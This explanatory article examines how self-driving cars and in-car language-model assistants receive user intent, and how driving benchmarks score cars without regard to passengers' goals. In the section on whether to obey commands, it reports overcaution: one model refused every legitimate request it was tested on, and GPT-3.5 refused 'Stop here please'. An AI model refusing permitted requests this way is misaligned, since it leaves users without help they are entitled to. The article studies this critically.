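# User intent in autonomous driving: why systems neglect what their users want, and attempts to change that

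## What a self-driving system is told about its user

Autonomous driving is the use of sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a car in traffic. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces its history from a radio-operated vehicle that ran in the United States in 1921, through a 1983 military research programme that first combined laser ranging, computer vision and automated control, to the autonomous taxis that nuTonomy ran in Singapore in 2016. For most of that time, the hard problem was getting a car down a road without hitting anything. Now that some cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, people also ask whether the car does what the person inside wants. Some researchers hold that designers have largely overlooked this question.

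The user is the person the car is driving for, and their intent is what they want from the drive. A woman riding to a railway station with a heavy suitcase might say "stop at the north entrance". This is a command, an explicit request about the present drive. She also gets carsick, so she wants the car to brake gently on every trip. This is a preference, a lasting wish about how the car drives. Her intent also includes unstated needs that she may not think to mention, such as room at the kerb to get the suitcase out.

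A car can act on what its user wants only if that information reaches the part of the system that makes the relevant choice. How much reaches it depends first on whether the user is driving or riding.

### Driver or passenger

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, provides the usual terms for how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system. It sorts driving features into six levels.

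| Level | What the system does while it is on | Role of the person in the driver's seat | If that person asks for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing sustained; it may warn or brake for a moment | Driver | Already has it |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or manages speed, but not both | Driver | Gets it at once |
| 2, partial | Steers and manages speed while the person watches the road | Driver | Gets it at once |
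| 3, conditional | Drives within set conditions and may ask the person to take over | "Fallback-ready user" | Gets it at once |
| 4, high | Drives within set conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop unaided | Passenger | May have to wait; some cars have no controls |
| 5, full | The same, wherever a typical human driver could manage | Passenger | May have to wait; some cars have no controls |

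Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 2 the person may have both feet on the floor, but has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to SAE's terms, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". UN Regulation No 171, in force from 22 September 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. In its introduction, UNECE (2024), the UN commission behind the regulation, also holds drivers responsible at all times and requires them to monitor both the surroundings and the system.

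At Level 3 the person need not watch the road but must be ready to take over within seconds. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody in the car has to drive. SAE International assigns these roles according to how the feature is designed, regardless of how people use it. Someone who stares at a phone while adaptive cruise control is on is negligent but still the driver. Someone behind the wheel of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature becomes a passenger when the feature comes on, then the driver again before the exit.

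A supervising driver never depends on the system to understand what they want, because they can brake, steer or switch it off. These are crude but reliable ways to express a wish. By contrast, a passenger in a car without controls has only the channels that the manufacturer provides, perhaps a screen, a microphone or a stop button. SAE gives the example of an emergency lever that makes the car stop, either on the shoulder or in its lane, depending on the system and the road. Even when a Level 4 car has a steering wheel, the system may delay the handover. In SAE's example, the car is in a fast convoy with small gaps, which a human might not be able to drive safely, so the system can move the car out of the convoy before giving up control.

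SAE International also uses the word "user" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include the dispatcher who sends out driverless cars and the remote assistant who helps one that is stuck. SAE notes that in a ride-hailing fleet, operators may automate the timing, the route and even the choice of destination to serve purposes "defined by the user". Here "user" means the dispatcher or the dispatching company, whose purposes may differ from the passenger's.

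In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, and found that the topics the taxonomy covers don't match what these groups need. They also concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to write. Intent is an obvious gap, because a level specifies who does the driving but not whose wishes the driving follows.

### One trip, stage by stage

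Following a 1985 scheme by J. A. Michon, SAE International divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort is trip planning, which covers whether, when and where to go, and by which roads. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding when to overtake. Operational effort is the split-second correction of steering and brakes. A system at Level 3 or above takes over all tactical and operational effort, while SAE leaves strategic decisions to the user. So the woman with the suitcase chooses her destination, but the system decides how to drive there, which includes much of what she cares about, like the braking and the exact spot at the kerb. SAE describes roles and imposes no requirements, so a manufacturer is free to hand some tactical choices back to her.

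The user starts a trip by entering a destination in an app or on a screen. She has almost complete control over this choice, provided the service covers the place. Route-planning software then searches a map for a sequence of roads, usually the quickest, though she may be able to pick another route or add a stop. If she cares which side of the station she arrives on, this is the easiest time to say so, because everything that follows depends on the endpoint.

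Most of this information is lost at the next step, because many driving models never receive the route itself, only a navigation command, a coarse signal that the route planner issues at each junction. *From Human Intention to Action Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2025) lists the typical commands as "turn left", "turn right" and "go straight". A choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. "Turn left" cannot distinguish a passenger who wants the north entrance from one who wants the taxi rank across the road, or indicate that a passenger has a suitcase.

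Perception software combines readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a picture of the car's surroundings, including lanes, signals, vehicles and pedestrians. Prediction software estimates where each moving thing will go over the next few seconds. Users have almost no influence on either stage. A supervising driver can brake after noticing something the sensors missed. A passenger who spots her brother waving from the kerb cannot point him out to the car unless it accepts speech and can match her words to what its cameras record.

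Planning software combines the picture, the forecasts and the navigation command into a trajectory, the series of positions planned for the car over the next few seconds. Zheng and colleagues write it as a list of K points on a map seen from above, each with coordinates (x, y). If the points are a fixed time apart, they set the car's speed as well as its path. Riders have opinions about the choices made at this stage, such as how closely to follow the van in front, whether to overtake it, how early to brake and where along the kerb to stop. A preference for gentle braking has no effect unless it reaches the planner, which some cars allow through a setting for driving style or following distance.

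The last stage in the chain is control software, which converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking many times a second. A supervising driver can step in at this stage through the wheel and pedals, but a passenger without them can at most ask for a stop. A remote assistant may well have more influence on the driving than the passenger does, because when a driverless car meets roadworks it cannot handle, the assistant can send it a new path or, in SAE's terms, "revised goals".

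### Modules, end-to-end models and language

The stages of that trip are those of a modular system, in which engineers develop and tune each part separately. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, treats this as the conventional design. Modules give engineers clear places to build in a user's wishes. To offer a "relaxed" mode, for example, they can lengthen the minimum gap in the planner, cap the braking force, and check afterwards that the car respects both limits. But they have to foresee each wish and add a setting for it, and they don't add one for a request as specific as "pull in behind the flower stall". The design also has weaknesses unrelated to users. According to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), errors accumulate from one module to the next, and engineers optimise the modules for inconsistent objectives.

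An end-to-end model replaces the chain of modules with one neural network that turns sensor readings directly into a trajectory or controls. Researchers train it to imitate recorded human driving, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model drives and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. According to Chen and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University pioneered neural networks for guiding vehicles in 1989. A single network avoids the mismatch between modules, but it removes the places where an engineer could specify what a user wants. For example, nobody can look up the minimum gap and change it, because it is implicit in millions of learned weights. Many end-to-end models without language accept navigation commands, but a passenger can express little with "left", "right" and "straight". *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* argues, a little too strongly, that such models offer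 no principled way to steer their behaviour with explicit commands.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, adds text to the inputs. It is a neural network that takes camera images and text and outputs a driving trajectory or controls. Zheng and colleagues write the task, in slightly simplified notation, as

T = π(O, I | θ)

where O is the recent history of sensor readings, I is the instruction in ordinary language, θ stands for the network's learned weights, and π is the policy, the rule that turns these inputs into a trajectory T. Their own baseline model is a fair illustration of how the sentence gets in. An image encoder reduces the view from the front camera to a string of numerical codes, called tokens. A second component does the same for the sentence. The model joins the two strings and feeds them to a large language model, which generates the plan. Words and scene therefore meet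 before any trajectory exists, and "behind the flower stall" can in principle pick out a spot in the picture.

However, the formula does not require T to depend on I. A network that produced the same trajectory for every sentence would also satisfy it, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether a given VLA follows its text input.

Processing language also takes time. The 2025 survey separates end-to-end VLAs, where one network must reason and act in real time, from dual-system designs, where a slower language model guides a faster planner. In a dual-system car, the user's words affect the trajectory only through the language model's output, so their effect depends on how much of that output the planner uses.

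### When the user's wish is a bad idea

A car that did everything its user asked would sometimes endanger people or break the law. Suppose a rider who is about to miss her train says "pull over here" on a blind bend. Stopping there would endanger her and whoever comes round the bend next. If she asks for 60 in a 50 zone, she is asking the car to break the speed limit. If she has it wait across the cycle lane by the entrance to shorten her walk, cyclists have to swerve into traffic. Lasting preferences can cause the same problem less obviously. When an impatient rider prefers a short following distance, for example, the people in the car ahead bear part of the risk.

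A supervising driver can settle such conflicts on the spot and is responsible for the result, but in a driverless car the manufacturer has to settle most of them in advance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. They require manufacturers to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human and comply with traffic rules. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that the draft centred on a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. That argument has to hold for any command the manufacturer lets passengers give.

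People other than passengers may also give the car orders. In an April 2026 proposal on the UN rules, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom listed instructions from "road safety agents" that a system should be able to respond to. They include orders to pull over, to avoid a particular road and not to overtake, each of which may conflict with what a passenger in a hurry wants.

A system can also compromise between obeying and refusing. A taxi driver whose passenger says "here, please" on a bend will usually stop just past it, and the passenger will be content. SAE's delayed handover similarly gives the person what they asked for once it is safe. To find such a compromise, a system needs some representation of what the person wanted, which "go straight" does not provide.

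### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Before a driving model is used on the road, researchers test it on recordings or in simulation. In an open-loop test, the model plans a trajectory from the sensor data of a recorded drive, and researchers compare the plan with what the human driver did, typically by measuring the distance between the two. The plan doesn't affect the sensor data that follows, so even if it would have taken the car half a metre towards the kerb, the next image still shows the road from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the model does the driving, usually in a simulator such as CARLA, and its actions determine what happens next. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it has to recover from there, perhaps with a simulated cyclist alongside.

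Open-loop tests are cheap and use real footage, but each recording shows only one way to make the drive. Zheng and colleagues object that several paths can fulfil the same intention. A model that stops at the north entrance, ten metres beyond where the recorded driver stopped, has done what the woman asked and still gets a worse score. A closed-loop test can accept either spot, but it measures whether the car followed her wishes only if its designers write them into the task. Otherwise, a car can complete the simulated route without a collision and still let her out on the wrong side of the station.

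## The claim that designers overlook intent, and its first test on spoken commands

In *Human-Centric Autonomous Systems With LLMs for User Command Reasoning* (November 2023), Yang, Zhang and four colleagues from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the truck maker Scania acknowledge that driving research has made progress in perception, planning and end-to-end models. But they write that several aspects are "often overlooked", among them "taking into consideration human intent". They argue that people will want to talk to their cars, and that large language models (LLMs), networks trained on vast amounts of text, already contain enough knowledge of the world to interpret what people say. Designers should therefore use an LLM to work out what a user's command requires of the car, an idea the researchers tested in an experiment.

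The experiment tests only whether LLMs can interpret commands. Yang and colleagues base their claim that designers overlook intent on a citation to Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 122 earlier surveys.

### Who overlooked the user?

Chen and colleagues never state in their survey that designers overlook intent. They predict that automation will make human-factors problems more complex instead of removing them. For future work, they recommend interfaces that build mutual understanding and trust with people inside and around the car, cars that understand "user characteristics and personalities", and a human-machine hybrid intelligence in which machines learn from people. These recommendations imply only that the work is unfinished. A few sentences after the "often overlooked" remark, Yang and colleagues more accurately describe the survey as stressing the need to consider human behaviour.

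The survey's statistics support this claim better than its prose does. Of the 122 surveys that Chen and colleagues sort by theme, half (61) concern perception, including localization and prediction. Only one is about the human-machine interface, and it covers pedestrians who encounter autonomous vehicles rather than users.

However, this count misses some research on users. Under "control", Chen and colleagues list a 2017 survey on recognising a person's driving style, with 372 citations, and a 2020 review of the takeover requests that Level 3 cars make. Elsewhere they cite a 2019 survey on personalising driver assistance. Each of these topics had enough research to survey years before Yang and colleagues wrote.

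The charge therefore fits the machine-learning researchers who built perception and planning models, many of which received only "left", "right" or "straight" from the user, rather than human-factors engineers, who have always studied how people drive and use machines. Yang and colleagues presented their paper to machine-learning researchers, at a workshop of a 2024 computer-vision conference. Some in that field had already worked on what users want. In 2019, researchers at KU Leuven released Talk2Car, a dataset of passengers' commands that refer to things visible in a street scene. Its documentation, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, includes a request to park "behind the silver car", next to a particular lamppost.

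Another objection is that perception deserved to come first, since a car that fails to detect a cyclist can't safely carry out "pull over here", however well it understands the words. This is a good defence of the field's early priorities, but it gets weaker as perception improves, and it doesn't explain why researchers let users tell later models so little about what they want.

### Eight questions about each command

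The commands came from a challenge published by LLVM-AD, a workshop on language and vision models for driving. The dataset contains 1,099 requests to a vehicle in text form, such as "Overtake the car in front of me". Each has eight labels, which record whether the request requires certain parts of the car or certain information, and whether carrying it out might break traffic law. The organisers score answers by question-level accuracy, the share of individual answers that match the labels, and command-level accuracy, the share of commands for which all eight answers match.

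Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they accessed online, and two models with downloadable weights that could in principle run on board the vehicle, Llama-2-70b-Chat and CodeLlama-34b-Instruct. They did not train the models further, so all information about the task came from the prompt, which has three parts. The first part explains the eight questions and asks for a yes or no with a reason at each step. The second gives a few worked examples. The example for "Call my friend Carol" includes answers to all eight questions and ends with the string [0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0], where 1 means yes. The third part is the command to classify.

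One of the commands was "Make an illegal U-turn here". GPT-4 answered yes to the first question because the car would have to sense its surroundings to turn, and no to the second because nothing inside the cabin was involved. It also answered that the car would need its position and driving controls, but not entertainment, personal data or a network connection. It answered yes to the last question because the command was risky and the turn illegal. The result was [1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1].

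This string correctly marks the request as possibly illegal, but it doesn't record that the request was for a U-turn. "Run the next red light" would presumably produce the same eight digits. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 kinds of command, far more than the three that a typical navigation command allows, but they sort commands by the equipment involved. A passenger who asks for an illegal U-turn probably wants to go back the way she came. The string doesn't record this either, so the car has no basis for offering a legal turn at the next junction.

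The table below gives GPT-4's answers for the U-turn, then the accuracy of three methods on all 1,099 commands. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the keyword rules, a baseline that looks for particular words in each command.

| Does the command involve... | U-turn | Keyword rules | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sensing the surroundings? | Yes | 62.33% | 88.63% | 93.18% |
| in-cabin monitoring? | No | 74.52% | 86.44% | 74.89% |
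| the car's exact position? | Yes | 69.70% | 90.17% | 91.54% |
| vehicle control? | Yes | 65.15% | 87.44% | 88.63% |
| the entertainment system? | No | 87.99% | 96.09% | 94.45% |
| the user's personal data? | No | 70.43% | 80.98% | 85.99% |
| access to an outside network? | No | 58.60% | 87.90% | 91.99% |
| a possible breach of traffic law? | Yes | 64.79% | 86.62% | 91.54% |
| *Average over the questions* | | 69.19% | 88.03% | 89.02% |
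| *All eight answers right* | | 4.09% | 36.21% | 38.03% |

### How small errors compound

GPT-4 answered 89.02% of the questions correctly but got all eight right for only 38.03% of the commands, or 418 of 1,099. The drop looks alarming, but simple arithmetic accounts for it. If errors on different questions are independent, the chance of getting all eight right is the product of the eight accuracies:

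0.9318 × 0.7489 × 0.9154 × 0.8863 × 0.9445 × 0.8599 × 0.9199 × 0.9154 ≈ 0.387

This is 38.7%, less than a percentage point from the observed figure. The score could have reached 74.9%, GPT-4's accuracy on its worst question, if its errors had all fallen on the same commands, and would have been about 12% if no two errors had fallen on the same command. The match suggests that GPT-4's errors were spread widely across the commands rather than concentrated in a small group of difficult ones. It made a little under one error per command on average.

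The same multiplication gives 35.8% for GPT-3.5 and 20.8% for Llama-2-70b-Chat, close to the observed 36.21% and 21.29%. For CodeLlama it gives 9.3%, well below the observed 16.28%, so that model's errors must have clustered on certain commands.

To get all eight answers right for 90% of commands, a model would need to be right about 98.7% of the time on each question, assuming independent errors. The all-or-nothing score also gives every error the same weight, although missing a breach of traffic law matters far more in a car than wrongly thinking a request needs the entertainment system. GPT-4 got the traffic-law question wrong for 93 commands.

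Yang and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. To save money, they used GPT-3.5 and 100 commands, which ChatGPT had picked to match the full set. Without explanations or examples, the model got 13% of commands entirely right. Explaining the questions in one paragraph raised this to 22%, and explaining them step by step raised it to 26%. Examples alone gave 35%, examples with the paragraph 42%, and examples with the steps 40%. The examples clearly helped, but with only 100 commands the margin of error is nearly ten points, so the experiment can't show which form of explanation is better. In the second ablation, which used the step-by-step prompt throughout, one example gave 23% and two gave 40%, while a third and fourth added almost nothing.

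Yang and colleagues conclude that success depends on both the model and the prompt. But the examples may have partly taught GPT-3.5 the labellers' habits, such as what they count as "personal data", which a model might not know even if it understands the request.

### The trouble with "in-cabin monitoring"

GPT-4's results on in-cabin monitoring, its worst question, support that reading. It scored 74.89%, well below GPT-3.5 and about level with the keyword rules. Yang and colleagues found that in 259 of its 276 errors, GPT-4 had answered yes where the label was no. They counted 155 errors that concerned multimedia, such as phone calls, radio or video, and 71 that concerned alerts to the people in the car. They blame a vague definition and doubt that GPT-4's answers can be called wrong.

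Yang and colleagues' own prompt caused most of the vagueness. LLVM-AD defines in-cabin monitoring as sensors, such as cameras and thermometers, that monitor the occupants and conditions inside the car. The prompt included this definition but added that the term covers everything in the cabin, including seats, windows, doors, the multimedia system and the alert system. Its worked example made this worse by giving "Call my friend Carol" a 1 as the second digit, which means that a phone call requires in-cabin monitoring. GPT-4 then lost marks on phone calls, among other requests. GPT-3.5 did much better, so the wording can't be the whole explanation, though GPT-4 may have applied the wider definition more literally.

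Roughly 13 points of GPT-4's shortfall in the headline score come from the in-cabin question, which the researchers and the labellers interpreted differently. Without that question, its accuracies on the other seven multiply to about 52%.

Some of the other labels are debatable too. For "Alert me when a car is in blind spot while changing lanes", GPT-4's answers differed from the labels on four questions, and Yang and colleagues think GPT-4 was right on two of them. One is whether the request needs vehicle control. GPT-4 answered yes, since the car has to change lanes. The label is no, which makes sense if a person is steering and wants only a warning. The right answer depends on whether the user is a driver or a passenger, which the dataset doesn't specify.

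### From sorting commands to carrying them out

The study involves no driving, and the models read one sentence at a time, without a street scene, earlier conversation or a chance to ask questions. A perfect answer about "Overtake the car in front of me" would establish only that overtaking needs sensors, a position and control of the car. The car would still have to find a gap in the traffic and work out whether the user only wants to pass this slow lorry or is in a hurry generally. The study also doesn't test whether driving models act on language at all.

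GPT-4's scores are now out of date, and carmakers are putting much newer assistants on sale. According to *A milestone for human vehicle interaction* (DiIanni, 2026), BMW's assistant, built on Amazon's Alexa+ technology, was due to reach customers in 2026, starting with the iX3. The tests have also become harder. *MAC-SLU* (2025), a Chinese benchmark based on real in-car commands, distinguishes 81 intents and includes requests that combine as many as five. Errors compound here too, since an assistant that gets each of five intents right 95% of the time gets all five right only 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues' conclusion about prompts is now dated. According to *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (2025), models that reason before answering do significantly better even with simpler prompts.

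Newer benchmarks also require the assistant to act. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), built at BMW and Augsburg University, simulates a car in which an assistant has 58 tools for actions such as opening the sunroof or changing the route, and must obey 19 rules. Another LLM plays the user. Some requests are impossible because the researchers have removed a tool, and a good assistant says it can't fulfil them. Others are ambiguous. In one example, a user asks the assistant to open the sunroof but doesn't say how far. The car has a stored preference of 50%, but the assistant opens the sunroof completely without looking up the preference.

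Kirmayr and colleagues run every task three times, because a user needs an assistant that works every time. On the ambiguous requests, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 68% of tasks but all three times on only 36%. It failed all three trials on about a third of the tasks and had mixed results on another third. Unlike GPT-4's scattered errors, GPT-5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Its success rate in a single trial was 46%, so if trials were independent, it would have passed all three on about 10% of tasks and at least one on 84%. By June 2026, the best model on Kirmayr and colleagues' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 58% across all task types when all three trials had to succeed.

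Entrants to a later CAR-bench competition improved on this by changing the software around the model. *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) leaves the LLM to interpret the user's intent and uses ordinary program code to enforce fixed rules, such as the ban on using high beams with fog lights. On the organisers' 30 hidden tasks, this system and the runner-up in its category each succeeded in 57 of 90 trials, but it won by 60% to 50% because it succeeded in all three trials on 18 tasks, compared with 15 for the runner-up. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM compare successful and failed attempts and write reusable instructions from the differences. With GPT-5.6-Sol, it reached 70% on the hidden tasks. The method also raised GPT-5.5 from 59.9% to 94.5% on the public tasks, but that result is a less reliable guide than the hidden score because the public tasks had helped shape the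 instructions.

Assistants also have difficulty remembering what users want. *VehicleMemBench* (2026) tests them on the changing preferences of several people who share a car. Current models carry out requests well when given the relevant memories, but struggle to build and search a record of those preferences themselves.

### Whether to obey, and how fast

Yang and colleagues' eighth question identifies a possible breach of traffic law but doesn't settle what the car should do. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address that decision in *From Intent to Action*. They wrote 202 scenarios, each with a command, a speaker, the state of the vehicle and the functions available. The model must choose among seven responses, including carrying out the command, refusing, asking for clarification, asking for confirmation and leaving the action to the driver. For example, an assistant may unlock the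 doors of a parked car but should refuse the same command, given with the same intent, at motorway speed.

Agreement with the reference decisions ranged from 40.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, to 89.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The three strongest models recognised all 16 emergencies, but each approved two or three commands, out of 161, that it should not have carried out immediately. Afroze and colleagues therefore want a separate layer of software to check permissions and the vehicle's state before the vehicle carries out a command.

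Their experiment with Llama 3.2 3B also shows how a safety score can hide the neglect of users. When the prompt contained only general safety advice, the model never wrongly carried out a command, but it also refused all 41 requests that it should have granted. Its overall agreement was 28.2%, the same as a program that refuses everything.

Afroze and colleagues assume an accurate transcript and include few commands about the driving itself. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) covers both gaps. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, spoke 30 driving commands into a laptop running Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes speech and has an LLM select a script to control the vehicle. They worked in a sandbox, so again no car moved. In one run, the transcriber turned "I want to leave easily after the event" into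 Welsh. In another, it returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a lane change to the left. GPT-3.5 refused the command "Stop here please".

Delay was a problem even when the system recognised the words correctly. With GPT-5.2, it took an average of 3.1 seconds to turn speech into a script. A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in that time. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the longest delay was 105 seconds. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for autonomous racecars, reports a similar trade-off between accuracy and speed on 85 commands. Online models were generally more accurate but often too slow, while local models were faster but made more mistakes.

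It is harder to say how well the LLMs in the York study understood the commands. GPT-5.2 agreed most often with Talk2Drive's keyword rules, on 21 of the 30, but Feakins and colleagues warn that these rules are not a record of correct behaviour. Where a model disagreed with the rules, its choice might have fitted the driver's intent better, or it might have been dangerous. A match may not show that a model understood the driver either. For "Please speed up", the rules select a move into the left lane, and all four LLMs scored a match by choosing the same move.

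## How driving benchmarks score a car, and what happens when the passenger's goal is scored

The command studies mostly tested whether a system understands words, without a moving car. Researchers rank driving models on benchmarks, which are shared test sets with fixed scoring rules, so a team that wants a high rank will work on whatever the rules count. The rules of three widely used benchmarks, NAVSIM, nuPlan and Bench2Drive, are public, so anyone can work out how ignoring the passenger affects a car's score.

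### The NAVSIM score, term by term

The usual open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the planned trajectory and the recorded one. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, also object that this penalises safe plans that differ from the recording. Their benchmark gives a model the sensor readings from one real traffic scene, and the model returns a single trajectory for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score, which Dauner and colleagues call the PDM Score after a rule-based planner, lies between 0 and 1:

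PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collision". It is 0 if the car causes a crash with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road surface. The rest of the score is multiplied by these two terms, so causing one crash with a cyclist reduces the score for the scene to 0.

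The terms in the brackets form a weighted average. TTC, time to collision, drops to 0 if at any moment the car would soon hit something if it kept its speed and heading. C, comfort, depends on whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits. EP, ego progress, is the distance the car covers along its route, divided by the rule-based planner's estimate of how far it could safely have gone.

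No term in the score depends on a passenger's command or preference. Progress comes closest, since passengers usually want to get somewhere, but rewarding it amounts to assuming that every passenger wants to go as far as is safely possible in the next four seconds. Even the human drivers in the recordings don't do that. They score 94.8 out of 100, with perfect marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but their progress averages only 87.5%. Progress has a weight of five-twelfths, so the missing 12.5 points lower the total by 5.2, which accounts for the whole gap.

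### One request, three outcomes

Suppose the woman with the suitcase is approaching the station at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, and says "stop at the north entrance". The entrance is 16 metres ahead, and a café door is 20 metres ahead. The road is clear, and the rule-based planner finds that the car could safely cover 32 metres in four seconds. The car can brake evenly and stop at the entrance, hold its speed for a second and then brake to stop at the café, or drive on. Assume all three options are legal, smooth and free of collisions, so every term except progress equals 1.

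| What the car does | Progress (EP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the north entrance, as she asked | 16 / 32 = 0.5 | (2.5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.79 |
| Stops at the café | 20 / 32 = 0.625 | (3.125 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.84 |
| Drives past both | 32 / 32 = 1 | (5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 1.00 |

The car that follows the passenger's request gets the lowest score, even though one that disregards it completely gets full marks. If she had asked for the café and the car had stopped at the entrance instead, it would have lost five points, but only because the entrance is nearer.

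NAVSIM's test set is unlikely to contain a scene like this. To screen out faulty annotations, Dauner and colleagues drop every scene in which the human driver's trajectory scores below 0.8. If the other terms are perfect, the score falls below 0.8 when the driver covered less than 52% of the safe distance the planner calculated. A driver who pulled in at the north entrance would have scored 0.79, so the filter would have removed the scene. The filter therefore tends to exclude scenes where a driver stops for a reason that only the people in the car know.

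NAVSIM is still in use. *BLUE*, a 2026 paper on efficient vision-language-action models, *BLUE* (2026), reports results on it with the same five terms.

### What nuPlan and Bench2Drive add

NAVSIM's formula is a simplified version of the older nuPlan benchmark's. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which is built on 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its closed-loop test typically lasts 15 seconds. Its formula has two multipliers that NAVSIM's lacks, for making some progress and for staying out of oncoming traffic, and also includes speed-limit compliance in the weighted average. The weights are 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

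nuPlan scores progress relative to what the human driver did in the same scene, which is fairer to a car that stops on purpose. If the recorded driver went 80 metres and stopped at the north entrance, a car that does the same gets full marks. A car that stops four metres short still gets 0.95 for progress and 0.98 overall, and one that stops four metres past the entrance loses nothing because the progress score is capped at 1.

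Karnchanachari and colleagues included places where passengers get in and out, such as the crowded forecourts of Las Vegas casinos. But they define the corresponding scenario in their planning competition as crossing a pick-up and drop-off area "while not stopped", so a planner can do well there without letting anyone out.

Bench2Drive, by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), tests a driving model in the CARLA simulator on 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one difficult situation, such as an accident ahead or a vehicle cutting in. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. According to *SafeDrive* (2026), the factor is 0.5 for every collision with a pedestrian. The success rate is a stricter measure that counts only routes the car finishes with no infraction other than driving too slowly (*Bench2Drive-Plan*, 2026).

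These scores depend on a destination. A car that stops 15 metres short completes 90% of the route and fails the success test. However, benchmark designers fix the destination in advance, and there is no passenger to ask for a different one.

*SimLingo* (2025) points out that on longer CARLA routes, the same kind of formula may score a car higher for stopping early than for finishing with more infractions. For example, a car that stops after 60% of a route with no infractions scores 60, while one that finishes but hits a pedestrian scores 50. The second car is unacceptable, but the first also fails its passenger, who never reaches the destination. Bench2Drive's routes are too short for this trade-off to arise.

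Bench2Drive also reports efficiency, which compares the car's speed with nearby traffic, and comfort. These are closer to what a passenger might care about. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how one trained model can serve different tastes. The method finds which speeds are safe enough, then picks one. When it picked the fastest speed instead of the middle one, efficiency rose from 176 to 253, but the driving score fell from 74.3 to 69.5 and the success rate from 49% to 40%. A passenger late for a train might like the faster setting, but the lower success rate means that more routes ended in an infraction or went unfinished.

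Bench2Drive's comfort score rewards cars for standing still. It divides each drive into one-second segments and counts the comfortable ones, and a stationary car passes every time, so a car stuck behind a parked van would score well. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from BMW and two universities, compared eight models and found that comfort correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.97) with the time the car spent stationary. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort per metre driven and corrected several coding errors, the correlation fell to 0.06.

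### Where the route information comes from

The models in these tests do receive some information about where to go. In NAVSIM it is the usual navigation command of left, straight or right, which Dauner and colleagues derive from the lane graph, a map of how lanes connect. In earlier work on nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives, most planning models received a command computed from the end of the human driver's trajectory, which revealed part of what they were supposed to predict. Dauner and colleagues chose the lane graph to avoid this flaw.

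Bench2Drive gives the car a command, such as "left" or "right", and a target point, which is a pair of coordinates on the road ahead. The target point can carry much more information than the command, and in principle it could mark the exact spot where the passenger wants to get out. But software takes both from a route that the benchmark's designers drew from start to finish.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes discards the model's steering and aims the car at a target point on the route instead, in some scenarios for more than half of all frames. On a 10-route subset, a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the target point scored 48.57. UniAD and VAD, two well-known end-to-end models, scored 53.42 and 52.37. When the researchers stopped the controller from overruling the models, VAD's score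 barely changed, but UniAD's fell to 19.76. Ten routes is a small sample, but the size of UniAD's drop suggests that a good route-following score may come from the test software and be weak evidence that a model responds to directions.

### Intention-Drive scores the request itself

Zheng and colleagues, from the University of Macau and the carmaker Zeekr, built Intention-Drive, a benchmark that does score the user's goal. They released it in December 2025 as a work in progress. Its 1,359 training scenes and 600 test scenes come from OpenScene, a collection of real drives. They cite an unrelated project that is also called OpenScene, but their description fits the driving dataset on which NAVSIM is based. If they used that dataset, Intention-Drive differs from NAVSIM mainly in its added text and its scoring.

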